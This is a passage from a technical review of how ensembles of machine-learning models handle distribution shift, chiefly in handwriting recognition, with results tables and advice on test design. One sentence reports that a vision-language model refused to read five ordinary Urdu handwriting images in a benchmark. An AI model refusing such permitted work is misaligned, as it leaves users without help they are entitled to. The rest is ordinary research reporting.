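On real forms, one person usually writes a whole number. Wagstaff used the recovered writer labels to assemble 10,000 five-digit ZIP codes, each in the hand of a single test writer. Her best network misread 0.83% of single digits and 2.99% of the codes. If errors were independent, it would have misread about 4.1% of the codes. She attributes such differences to the different mix of digits in ZIP codes and to some digits being harder than others. Errors may also cluster among people with poor handwriting, so that several fall in the same code.

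### Ensembles on writers they have not seen

*Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (Klaß, Lorenz et al., 2022) tested ensembles with and without writer overlap between the training and test data. The data come from a ballpoint pen with motion and force sensors, so the networks classify recorded movements instead of images. The 119 right-handed and nine left-handed participants each wrote the English alphabet six times.

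The researchers trained deep ensembles of ten networks and compared them with the best single networks from an earlier paper on the same data. The networks classified lowercase letters, uppercase letters, and both together (52 classes). The table gives results for right-handed writers.

| Task | Writers | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | Also in training | 84.62% | 83.43% | −1.2 |
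| Lowercase | New | 76.85% | 73.41% | −3.4 |
| Uppercase | Also in training | 89.89% | 90.31% | 0.4 |
| Uppercase | New | 83.01% | 81.26% | −1.8 |
| Both | Also in training | 70.50% | 75.51% | 5.0 |
| Both | New | 64.13% | 64.21% | 0.1 |

The ensemble's gain was 2.2 to 4.9 points smaller on new writers in all three tasks. The evidence is mixed on question (b), whether the gain before a shift predicts the gain after it. Ranking the tasks by gain gave the same order for familiar and new writers, but a small gain on uppercase letters became a loss, and a 5-point gain on the combined task almost vanished.

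These gains are hard to interpret because the single networks used as the baseline are not the ensemble's own members, and both columns show the best of several network designs for each task. The ensemble's members may have been weaker than the published networks, which would explain why averaging ten of them was sometimes less accurate than using one published network.

The baseline alone does not explain why the gain shrank, though. Klaß and colleagues also tested SWAG, which takes less compute and averages the predictions of many slightly different sets of weights from a single training run. SWAG's gains over the same published networks did not shrink. They were −0.2, −2.3 and 2.0 points on familiar writers and 0.1, −0.8 and 2.0 points on new ones.

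Left-handed writers were a much harder test. When the training data contained only right-handed people, accuracy on left-handed people was between 33% and 50%, depending on the task and method. Left-handed people hold and move the pen differently, which affects the sensor readings as well as the writing style. There were also only nine left-handed writers. The published tables don't include a single ordinary network's result on these writers, so nobody can calculate the ensemble's gain from them.

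The ensembles also failed to signal that the left-handed data were unfamiliar. On left-handed writing, the members of ensembles trained only on right-handed writers often made the same errors, and these ensembles disagreed less and were more confident than ensembles trained on both groups. Their calibration error on it was 24 percentage points, compared with about 7 for ensembles whose training data included left-handed writers.

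For images, a researcher could directly test an ensemble on new writers by training it on AHCD and scoring it on Hijja, or the reverse. El Khayati and colleagues and the 2025 stacking study both tested only within each collection. The two collections differ in more than their writers, because AHCD holds isolated letters and Hijja also includes the forms that letters take inside words. Even so, the result would be better evidence of how ensembles handle new handwriting than another gain on a familiar collection.

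### From one collection to another

There is much more evidence on single recognisers. In *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024) trained eight recognisers on each of seven collections and tested each trained model on the other six, giving 336 shifted cases. The models read whole lines of text. The collections are in English, French, German, Latin and Spanish, and range from a medieval manuscript to French letters from 2011.

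The table shows each model's character error rate, averaged over collections. The shifted result uses the best of the six possible training collections for each test collection, so errors are typically higher than shown. For example, a CRNN had a 34.9% error rate on IAM after training on the best other collection, but averaged 57.4% across all six.

| Model | How it produces text | Error, same collection | Error, best other collection |
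|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | Slice by slice | 5.3% | 38.5% |
| VAN | Slice by slice | 6.7% | 37.4% |
| HTR-VT | Slice by slice | 7.5% | 41.2% |
| C-SAN | Slice by slice | 9.7% | 44.8% |
| VLT | Character by character | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| LT | Character by character | 6.5% | 45.1% |
| Kang | Character by character | 6.5% | 51.8% |
| Michael | Character by character | 7.2% | 53.9% |

CRNN had the lowest error before the shift, but VAN had the lowest after it. They differ by only 1.1 points, and CRNN still did better on three of the seven test collections. Across all eight models, the correlation between error before and after the shift is about 0.2, so error on the same collection was a poor guide to which of these models would transfer best.

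That is weaker evidence against a linear trend than it looks, because it comes from only eight models with similar errors before the shift. A trend might still appear among hundreds of models of very different quality. The averages in the first column also leave out collections on which a model failed to learn, so some cover only five of the seven. CRNN and VAN learned all seven, so the comparison between them is fair.

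How a model produces text mattered more than its size, which ranged from 1.7 million to 90 million parameters. The slice-by-slice models, which predict a character for each narrow strip of the line and merge the repeats, averaged 40.4% errors after the shift. The others, which write one character at a time using the characters they have already written, averaged 48.7%. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza suggest that the character-by-character models learn the patterns of the training language more strongly, which makes them less accurate when the text changes.

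Four of the seven collections were each written by one person, so a model trained and tested on the same one of these is tested on handwriting from its training data. Rodrigo, a Spanish manuscript from 1545, has about 20,000 training lines by one writer. After training on Rodrigo, CRNN had an error rate of only 1.7% on that collection but 65.7% on IAM. Models trained on IAM, which has many writers, usually transferred better, and IAM was the best source in 33 of 56 combinations of model and test collection. More writers do not guarantee better transfer, though. Rimes, the French collection, has about 1,300 writers, twice as many as IAM, but was the best source in only six combinations.

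In *Handwritten Text Recognition*, Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025) report that error on IAM fell from 18.2% for a 2009 system to 2.4% for one from 2024. They argue that part of this progress comes from overfitting to familiar test sets, and call for tests on other collections and languages.

### Is it the text or the handwriting?

Moving from IAM to Rodrigo changes the writer, the language, the century and the page. To separate these changes, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza measured how far collections differ in text and in appearance. For text, they compared how often sequences of one to five characters occur in each collection. For appearance, they trained a network to compress and redraw images from one collection and measured how badly it redrew images from another.

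They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that explain the correlations among many measurements. The factor that tracked the text distances had a correlation of 0.62 with error after the shift, and the factor that tracked the visual distances had a correlation of −0.3. The researchers conclude that text matters most and appearance modestly. But the negative sign means that error tended to be lower where the images differed more, which contradicts their conclusion about appearance. How badly a network redraws an image may be a poor measure of how hard the handwriting is to read.

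Their experiments with synthetic data allow a cleaner comparison because the training sets differed in language but had the same range of styles. They printed Wikipedia text in five languages with 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting. The table gives CRNN's error on each real collection after four kinds of training.

| Test collection | Best other real collection | Synthetic, best wrong language | Synthetic, right language | The collection itself |
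|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (English) | 34.9% | 19.5% | 11.9% | 6.4% |
| Washington (English) | 31.1% | 26.3% | 16.9% | 8.2% |
| Bentham (English) | 25.3% | 31.7% | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| Rimes (French) | 25.0% | 22.3% | 17.0% | 3.7% |
| Saint-Gall (Latin) | 33.6% | 25.8% | 21.4% | 7.2% |
| Rodrigo (Spanish) | 40.9% | 27.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| READ 2016 (German) | 78.7% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 5.2% |

Training in the right language lowered the error by 4 to 9 points on six of the seven collections. Little else about the training images changed, which supports the claim that text matters. On five of the seven, however, the remaining gap to the collection's own model was larger than this improvement. That gap includes the difference between fonts and real pens, as well as old spelling and vocabulary that Wikipedia lacks. The right language barely helped on the German documents, which date from the 15th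 to the 19th century, probably because modern fonts do not resemble the old script.

The language result matters less when only the writers change, since a firm that reads forms from new customers usually keeps the same language and kind of text. The 336 cases are therefore more relevant to moving to new archives than to new people filling in a familiar form. The drops of 6 to 8 points in the pen study are a closer guide to the effect of new writers.

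Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also tried to predict the error after a shift without labels from the new collection. Their estimates, based on measures such as the text distance and the error before the shift, were off by 10.9 points on average. That is accurate enough to warn an archive that a model will probably fail, but far too coarse to show whether an ensemble would be a point or two better than its members.

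### General models that read handwriting

All eight of those recognisers trained on a few thousand lines of handwriting. General vision-language models, which train on huge collections of images and text, have since changed how well a model can read handwriting without such training. In the 2024 study, three early ones (LLaVA 1.6, Kosmos-2 and InstructBLIP) had error rates of 75% to 95% on the seven collections. TrOCR, a specialist text recogniser, had error rates of 17.3% on the Washington letters and 17.9% on Bentham's manuscripts, but 92.6% on the old German documents.

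By 2026 the best general models could compete with specialist ones. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) ranks six systems on handwritten Urdu. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest character error, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, which beat UTRNet-Large, a recogniser trained on printed Urdu, by 4.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to read five images. Counting each refusal as a complete failure puts its error at 26.7% and doesn't change the ranking.

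Handwriting is still difficult for recognition models. In *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the character error rate on handwritten documents was 28.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 31.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 59.5% for GPT-5.1. Newer models have replaced all three. The rate can exceed 100% because invented text counts as an error, and DeepSeek-OCR reached 195% on Arabic documents in the same benchmark. In *WildHandBench* (2026), which includes handwritten tables, formulas and running text, the best of 18 models scored 71.85%. The two benchmarks use different documents, so their scores are not comparable.

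These models make it harder to know which writers are new to them. A researcher who trains a recogniser can keep the test writers out of the training set, but the developers of general models rarely list all the images they used. The Urdu benchmark's researchers could not rule out that their test images were in the models' pretraining data. The same doubt applies to MNIST, IAM and every other public collection, so testing an ensemble of such models on unfamiliar writers requires unpublished handwriting.

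## Does combining different kinds of models bring extra robustness?

Combining different kinds of models can bring extra robustness, mostly when one of them already loses less accuracy under the shift than ordinary models do. Developers can combine such a model with a standard one by averaging their predictions or their weights. Mixing network designs is not enough, since ensembles that did so stayed on the same trend as single networks. Training large networks to disagree usually makes the ensemble less accurate.

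### Pairing a standard model with a robust one

Training methods that protect a model against a shift often lower its in-distribution accuracy, so a developer may have a standard model that is more accurate before the shift and a robust model that is more accurate after it. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined such pairs without using any shifted data. They calibrated each model with temperature scaling on in-distribution validation data, then averaged the two models' probabilities with equal weights.

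The robust models came from several existing methods. One trains only the last layer of a pretrained network. Another withholds information, such as climate or location, that helps in familiar places but can mislead in new ones. For ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing it with captions such as "photo of an apple". The standard model was a fine-tuned version of CLIP.

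The eleven shifts between training and test data included going from satellite data on land outside Africa to data on land in Africa, from one set of wildlife cameras to cameras in new places, and from black and sloth bears to brown and polar bears.

| Model | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

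The ensemble matched or beat its better member on ten of the eleven shifted sets. On the remaining set, where models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, it closed 96% of the gap between its two members.

The ImageNet results come closest to answering question (c), whether an ensemble does better after a shift than a single model of equal in-distribution accuracy. The fine-tuned CLIP scored 81.7% on ImageNet and the ensemble 82.0%. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the fine-tuned model scored 52.4% and the ensemble at least 77.5%. The 0.3-point difference on ImageNet is far too small to explain this lead of at least 25 points.

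Much of that robustness came from one member, however, since zero-shot CLIP alone scored 77.5% on ImageNet-R. The ensemble kept this robustness and avoided CLIP's low accuracy on ImageNet, which was 68.4%. Kumar and colleagues also compared mixed pairs, which combine a standard model with a robust one, with pairs of the same kind on six datasets. After the shift, mixed pairs averaged 76.5%, compared with 76.2% for two robust models and 68.8% for two standard models. Before the shift, mixed pairs averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.7% for two robust models and 90.7% for two standard models. Pairing a robust model with a standard one instead of a second robust one therefore helped mainly before the shift.

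### Why the models need calibrating first

Averaging gives more influence to the more confident model, so an overconfident model can override a more reliable one. Suppose the robust model gives class A 80% and the standard model gives class B 65%, and both are calibrated. The average probability of A is 57.5%, so the ensemble chooses A. If training had made the standard model's logits five times too large, it would give B about 96%. Its own predictions and accuracy would not change, but the average probability of A would fall to 42% and the ensemble would choose B.

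Kumar and colleagues prove that equal weighting is the best rule under certain assumptions. Suppose the classes are equally common, both models are calibrated, and their outputs $s$ and $r$ are independent once the correct class is known. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y\mid s,r)\;\propto\;P(y\mid s)\,P(y\mid r)$$

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so no other way of combining the two outputs has a lower error. In practice, the method averages probabilities instead, which the researchers found slightly more reliable after a shift.

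Calibration raised average accuracy under shift from 73.1% to 74.7% over fourteen datasets, the eleven above and three with reversed shortcuts. It added 7.4 points on the shift from sketches to photographs but only 0.4 on the new animal species. Choosing the members' weights to maximise in-distribution validation accuracy gave an average accuracy under shift of 72.1%, lower than equal weights without calibration. These weights tend to favour the standard model because it is usually better on the validation data. On ImageNet-R, the ensemble with these weights scored 64.0%, 13.5 points below zero-shot CLIP.

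Calibration worsened under the shift, with average calibration error rising from 1.6% to 11.3% for the standard models and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust ones. On the African land data, the robust model was about 5 points more accurate than the standard one but 6 points less confident. The ensemble still scored 60.8%, slightly above the robust model's 60.4%. The ensemble's accuracy therefore depends on which model is more confident on the images where they disagree, not on which is more confident on average.

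### When the shortcut reverses

The theory also explains when a standard model stops helping. If the shortcut is missing after the shift, the standard model does not favor any class, and the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust model. If the evidence in both models' outputs weakens by the same factor, equal weighting remains the best rule. But if the shortcut is now associated with the wrong class, the standard model predicts that class with high confidence, and the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of its members.

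Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which a shortcut reverses between training and testing. In Waterbirds, water backgrounds appear with waterbirds in training and with land birds in testing. The other two are text datasets with shortcuts such as negation words. On all three, a model's score is its accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. The standard models averaged 60.9% and the robust ones 83.2%. Judging from the published averages, the ensembles scored about 75%, so adding the standard model to the robust one lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

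Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks rarely contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful, so success on eleven natural shifts does not rule out this failure. The theory also assumes that the shift leaves class proportions unchanged. If they change substantially, the ensemble can do worse than the robust model for that reason alone.

### Giving each member a different version of the image

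Developers can give each ensemble member a different version of the input instead of starting with a robust model. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, did this for tasks such as estimating the depth of every pixel in a photograph of a room. Simple programs convert the photograph into versions such as an edge map, a greyscale image or a blurred copy, and a separate network makes a prediction from each. Changing the photograph's brightness barely changes its edges, so the network that uses the edge map should be less affected. No single version works well under every kind of damage, because each discards some information.

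The method has three steps:

1. Each network learns to predict both the answer and its own uncertainty, the typical size of its error.
2. The researchers train the networks further on images with added noise and blur. This teaches each network to report more uncertainty when its error is larger, while a penalty keeps its predictions from changing.
3. For each pixel, the ensemble averages the predictions, giving each a weight proportional to one over its squared uncertainty.

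Suppose one network estimates a depth of 5 metres in a damaged photograph, with an uncertainty of 1 metre, and another estimates 2 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres. Inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 1 and 25, so the combined estimate is 2.1 metres. An unweighted average would be 3.5 metres.

Yeo and colleagues report that their ensembles were considerably more robust than deep ensembles of ordinary networks, both to types of corruption held out of training and to adversarial attacks. All methods used the same network architecture for these tasks. Showing effective robustness would still require comparing the methods at equal clean accuracy.

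The method depends on at least one version of the image surviving the damage at each pixel, and on the uncertainty estimates identifying that version. Step 2 is there to meet the second condition, because before this training, networks and deep ensembles often made poor predictions on damaged images without any rise in their uncertainty estimates.

### Training members to disagree on new data

Separately trained networks often learn the same shortcut because training favours the simplest cue that works. D-BAT, a method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, pushes a second network towards a different cue. The first network trains normally. The second trains on the same labelled data, but with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images from a different source. With two classes, the penalty for an unlabelled image is

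$$-\log\left(p_1 q_0+p_0 q_1\right)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the first network's probabilities for the two classes, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the second's. If both networks give the same class 95%, the penalty is 2.35. If they give opposite classes 95%, it is 0.10.

Suppose the first network recognises cows by the grass around them. A second network that also looked for grass would agree with the first on unlabelled photographs of animals on beaches, and would be penalised for agreeing. To disagree on those photographs and still classify the training photographs correctly, the second network has to use something else, such as the animal's shape.

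Averaging the two networks does not necessarily give the right answer. When they disagree with equal confidence, the average is close to 50% for each class, which shows uncertainty but not which network is right. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore suggest either averaging the networks or using some labelled data from the new source to choose the better one. They report that D-BAT reduced reliance on shortcuts on several datasets, but any gain from choosing one network with new labels is not a gain from averaging.

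The argument for the method assumes that some model is optimal on both the training data and the new source. The method also depends on the choice of unlabelled images, because if the background is as informative in them as in training, the penalty could push the second network away from a cue that works.

### The cost of forcing disagreement

Many other methods encourage members to disagree on the labelled training data. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested four of them on nearly 600 ensembles. Each method adds a term to the training objective that can reward or penalise disagreement.

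Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% of the ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. For an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with no reward to 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as accurate as before or more accurate.

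The researchers attribute the difference to the large networks' confidence. Most of these networks' predictions are already correct and confident, and members can disagree on such an image only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. For example, if four members each give the correct class 99% and one of them drops to 60%, the average falls to 89%. A method could avoid this by changing only the wrong predictions, but it would need a way to identify them. The rewards increased disagreement mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. Small networks make more uncertain and wrong predictions, so they have more to gain from disagreement.

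The pattern was the same on CIFAR10.1, but this is only weak evidence about shift because that test set does not reverse a shortcut. D-BAT also differs in rewarding disagreement only on data from another source, where the right answer may be unclear. Abe and colleagues count its reported benefits among those found for small networks, so its value for large ones remains uncertain.

Ensemble members can also differ because of their designs, without being trained to disagree. The researchers drew groups of four networks with different designs but similar accuracy, making 1,050 ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. When average member quality was equal, these ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of identical designs. Using better members helped much more, even though better networks disagreed less. This was also true on the shifted datasets CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C.

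### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Averaging the networks' weights avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, because the result is a single network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call their version WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a zero-shot model such as CLIP and then mix its original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

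$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ for developers who know nothing about the shift. Averaging the weights this way is the same as averaging the two models' logits if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, but not if it changes every layer, because a network's output is not a linear function of all its weights.

Fine-tuning tends to raise accuracy but reduce robustness. Fitting a new last layer raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 73.3% to 71.8%. WiSE-FT, applied to a fully fine-tuned model, raised average accuracy on these shifts by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points.

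The researchers also compared WiSE-FT with the fine-tuned model on six other shifts. WiSE-FT was 3.5 points better on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife cameras, 1.7 on CIFAR10.1, 2.1 on CIFAR10.2, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. Its accuracy on the original test sets was at most 0.3 points lower than the fine-tuned model's and often higher. The two models have the same pretraining and nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, so these gains are good evidence of effective robustness.

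The choice of baseline can still affect the size of the gain. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could greatly change a model's robustness, and that accuracy on the original data did not reveal the best settings. A more gently fine-tuned network might therefore be a stronger baseline. But WiSE-FT did better than several such alternatives, including fine-tuning stopped at different points.

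Model soups, a related method from 2022, average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of a network. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the WiSE-FT idea to mathematical reasoning. The method mixes weights from before and after fine-tuning to keep the varied answers of the less-trained model and the accuracy of the more-trained one.

### When averaged weights fail

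Two networks can make identical predictions with different weights, and averaging those weights can produce a network that predicts badly. For example, a network that computes $\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)$ outputs $|x|$ when its weights are 1 and −1, and also when they are −1 and 1, because the two units have only swapped roles. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the two networks' predictions would still give $|x|$.

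Weight averaging therefore usually works only for networks with a shared history, such as a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers check whether two networks are suitable by measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. The networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the line, but there is a barrier between them if it rises above the average of the losses at the two ends.

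Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, each on a different part of the training set. Even when the parts were random halves with the same mix of classes, all but the shallowest networks had barriers between the two copies when trained in batches of 32 images. Larger batches or smaller learning rates often removed the barriers. ResNets were the most sensitive to a difference in class mix. Giving one copy 20% of the images of some classes and the other 80% produced barriers in ResNets that did not appear with equal halves.

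An averaged network can perform poorly even when the barrier is low. In one experiment, the two copies trained on satellite images taken in different colours of light. The barriers were small or near zero, but the averaged networks' average precision was up to 15 points lower than the originals', and the drop was larger when the colours were further apart. On CIFAR-10, one kind of network showed no barrier, but averaging lowered its accuracy by about 16 points, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Developers should therefore measure the averaged network's accuracy directly.

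Networks whose weights are close enough to average also tend to share errors. The table compares ensembles of networks from the same connected region with ensembles of networks trained from different random starts. Both kinds average their members' predictions. "Same wrong answer" is the share of cases in which two members made the same mistake.

| Network | Members | Same wrong answer | Ensemble accuracy |
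|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | Connected | 19.7% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-22 | Different starts | 10.5% | 78.2% |
| VGG-11 | Connected | 19.6% | 72.9% |
| VGG-11 | Different starts | 11.2% | 78.0% |

The shift in these experiments was mainly between the two parts of the training data. The experiments show when weight averaging fails, but not how much accuracy a successfully averaged model keeps on data from a new source.

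### Choosing weights for a change in class frequencies

Members can also differ in which classes they get right, so the best weights depend on how common each class is. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) proposes a way to choose weights when a developer does not know how the class frequencies will change. The method, RSE, uses labelled data from before the shift and does not retrain the members.

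The developer first sets a target $\tau$ for the ensemble's Brier score at the usual class frequencies, leaving some slack above the best achievable score. RSE then looks for the weights $w$ with the lowest fragility, which is the smallest $\kappa$ such that, for every possible set of class frequencies $q$,

$$R(w,q)\le\tau+\kappa\,D(q,q_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the ensemble's expected Brier score, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the usual set of frequencies, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $q_{\text{ref}}$. Low fragility means the score worsens slowly as the frequencies change.

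The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the class frequencies at which the current ensemble does worst. To do this, it multiplies each class's usual frequency by $e^{r_j/\kappa}$, where $r_j$ is the ensemble's Brier score on class $j$, and rescales the results to sum to one. It then adjusts the members' weights to do better at those frequencies. For instance, if two equally common classes have Brier scores of 0.3 and 0.9 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the harder class rises from 50% to 77% of the data.

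The researchers combined eight language models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4, on two text datasets. In SST-5, the task is to rate the sentiment of a film review on a five-point scale, and in TREC it is to identify the type of answer a question needs. They replaced a growing share of the test data with examples of the class that the models found hardest. The table compares RSE with equal-weight soft voting. Where two shares appear, the first is for SST-5 and the second for TREC.

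| Share replaced | SST-5, equal weights | SST-5, RSE | Gain (points) | TREC, equal weights | TREC, RSE | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.1% | 48.0% | −4.1 | 77.6% | 77.6% | 0.0 |
| 31% / 32% | 43.8% | 44.2% | 0.4 | 72.8% | 75.9% | 3.1 |
| 45% / 46% | 39.8% | 42.5% | 2.7 | 70.4% | 75.1% | 4.7 |
| 56% / 57% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 4.3 | 69.0% | 74.6% | 5.6 |
| 65% / 66% | 34.8% | 40.5% | 5.7 | 67.6% | 74.4% | 6.8 |
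| 73% / 74% | 32.4% | 39.5% | 7.1 | 66.0% | 73.6% | 7.6 |
| 80% / 81% | 30.2% | 38.4% | 8.2 | 65.2% | 73.5% | 8.3 |
| 86% / 87% | 28.9% | 38.0% | 9.1 | 64.4% | 73.0% | 8.6 |
| 92% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 9.8 | 63.7% | 73.0% | 9.3 |
| 96% | 26.2% | 36.8% | 10.6 | 62.7% | 72.5% | 9.8 |
| 100% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 11.2 | 61.7% | 72.0% | 10.3 |

RSE was worse than equal weights on the usual SST-5 data but much better once the hardest class dominated. It overtakes equal weights when the replaced share reaches about 27%. A developer who compared the two only before the shift would have rejected RSE. The rows between 0% and 100% add little independent evidence, because each accuracy is close to a weighted average of the first and last rows.

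The last row is accuracy on one class, so much of the gain may come from favouring that class at the expense of others. The test also uses exactly the kind of shift that RSE protects against. Comparing RSE with its members is more informative for question (c). On SST-5, two members, Falcon-3-7B (48.5%) and GPT-OSS-20B (48.8%), scored within a point of RSE (48.0%) before the shift. At the most extreme shift they scored 25.6% and 35.2%, against 36.3% for RSE. On TREC, Phi-4 scored 77.2% before the shift and 67.2% at its most extreme, against 77.6% and 72.0% for RSE. RSE's lead over these similar single models at the most extreme shift ranged from 1.1 to 10.7 points. Eight single models are too few to fit a reliable trend, and RSE's scores in the last row had standard deviations of 3.6 and 5.0 points across random splits of the data.

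Gains were smaller on natural shifts in text. For online comments, Cetinkaya and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on the demographic group where it did worst. RSE scored 59.7%, compared with 57.7% for the best rival weighting method and 58.6% for the best single model. On news headlines from 2016 to 2018, using weights chosen on headlines from 2012 to 2015, RSE scored 78.8%, compared with 78.4% for the best rivals and 78.2% for the best single model. The researchers do not report results for equal-weight voting on either dataset. They also set the target $\tau$ separately for each dataset but kept the rival methods' settings fixed, which may have favoured RSE.

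### Which methods have shown effective robustness?

The evidence is strongest for WiSE-FT, which beat fine-tuned models across a wide range of shifts even though their in-distribution accuracy was nearly equal. There is similar evidence for calibrated ensembles on ImageNet-R, but they did worse than their robust member when shortcuts reversed. Every method in the table except rewarding disagreement on the training data uses information that an ordinary deep ensemble lacks.

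| Method | Extra information | Evidence of effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | Broad pretraining, such as CLIP's images and captions | Strong, on natural shifts |
| Calibrated standard and robust models | A robust model, plus validation data for calibration | Strong on ImageNet-R, but fails when shortcuts reverse |
| RSE | Members' errors on each class, and the assumption that class frequencies will change | Limited, with leads of 1.1 to 10.7 points over similar single models |
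| Cross-domain ensembles | Hand-chosen versions of each image, and damaged images with correct answers | Unclear, because the lead over deep ensembles is not at matched clean accuracy |
| D-BAT | Unlabelled images from another source, and sometimes labels to choose a member | Unclear, especially for large networks |
| Rewarding disagreement on training data | None | None for large networks, which usually became less accurate |

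## How should an ensemble be tested under shift?

A developer should test an ensemble on images from writers and devices absent from the training data, and compare it with single models that need as much compute to run. The developer should report the gains for new writers and new devices separately, next to the gain on ordinary test data, and should settle every design choice before seeing the shifted scores. Characters written by the same person tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify, so the number of writers in a test set can matter more than the number of images.

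### Holding out writers and devices

Suppose a firm reads handwritten order forms. It has forms from 500 customers, scanned on two office scanners. It expects forms from new customers, many of whom will photograph them with a phone. A random split of the images would test neither the new customers nor the phone photos, because the same customers and scanners would appear in both the training and test sets. The firm can separate the effects of the two changes with four test sets.

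| | Office scanners | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the training data | Forms that the firm kept out of training | The same forms, photographed |
| New customers | A change of writer | A change of both |

The top left cell is the in-distribution test. Photographing sheets that the firm has already scanned keeps the writers and text the same, so any difference in accuracy between the top-row cells comes from the device. Klaß and colleagues' pen study compared familiar writers with new ones, as the first column does. Of the handwriting benchmarks, EMNIST probably covers only the top left cell and AHCD only the bottom left, so neither can be used to measure how a gain changes with the writers.

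A result from one phone may not hold for another, so the firm should hold out several phone models and report the result for each. If the new forms also contain a different mix of characters, the firm should report accuracy for each character, because a change in the mix can by itself raise or lower the ensemble's gain.

### Damaging the images in steps

The firm can blur, darken or compress its held-out forms at several strengths, as the standard corruption benchmarks do, to see how the ensemble's accuracy gain changes as image quality falls. It can choose strengths that cover the range it expects in use and go slightly beyond it.

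The damage must also be unfamiliar to the models. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (Nouri, 2026) tested two networks on letters from EMNIST under ten conditions, including rotation, blur and thickened strokes. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 95.6% on clean images to an average of 95.4%, probably because it had trained on images with the same kinds of damage. Such a test shows whether training for known damage worked. To learn how an ensemble handles unexpected damage, the firm should keep at least one kind out of both training and validation.

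An average over strengths can also hide inconsistency, since a recogniser may read a character correctly at one strength and misread it at the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) scores general AI models on consistency, using 544 easy questions grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of questions on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The firm could likewise count a character as read only if the ensemble gets it right at every strength the firm expects in use.

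### Settling the design first

The firm should choose the members, voting weights and calibration using validation data from writers who appear in neither the training set nor the test sets. It should then score only that ensemble on each test set, since choosing among ensembles by test score inflates the measured gain. If it wants to tune for phones, it can tune on one phone and test on another.

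Nouri's study is a good model of this separation, although it does not involve an ensemble. It tests an extra training penalty that pushes apart letters a network often confuses, such as I and L. Of the 124,800 training images, Nouri used 106,080 to train a trial network, 6,240 to find the confused pairs and 12,480 to choose which version of each final network to keep. Nouri did not use the 20,800 test images for any of these decisions.

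The network with the penalty corrected 124 of the ordinary network's test errors but made 116 new ones, a gain of eight images. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.65. On the damaged images, the penalty helped in seven conditions, made no difference in one and hurt in two. With ten tests, a low p-value is more likely to appear by chance, so Nouri applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. The smallest p-value, for thickened strokes, rose from 0.08 to 0.81.

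Nouri states two limits that also apply to many ensemble studies. The experiment used only one random seed, and McNemar's test does not account for variation between training runs. The experiment also used only one dataset, so the result may not hold for other handwriting. EMNIST's random split probably put the same writers in the training and test sets, which Nouri does not list as a limit.

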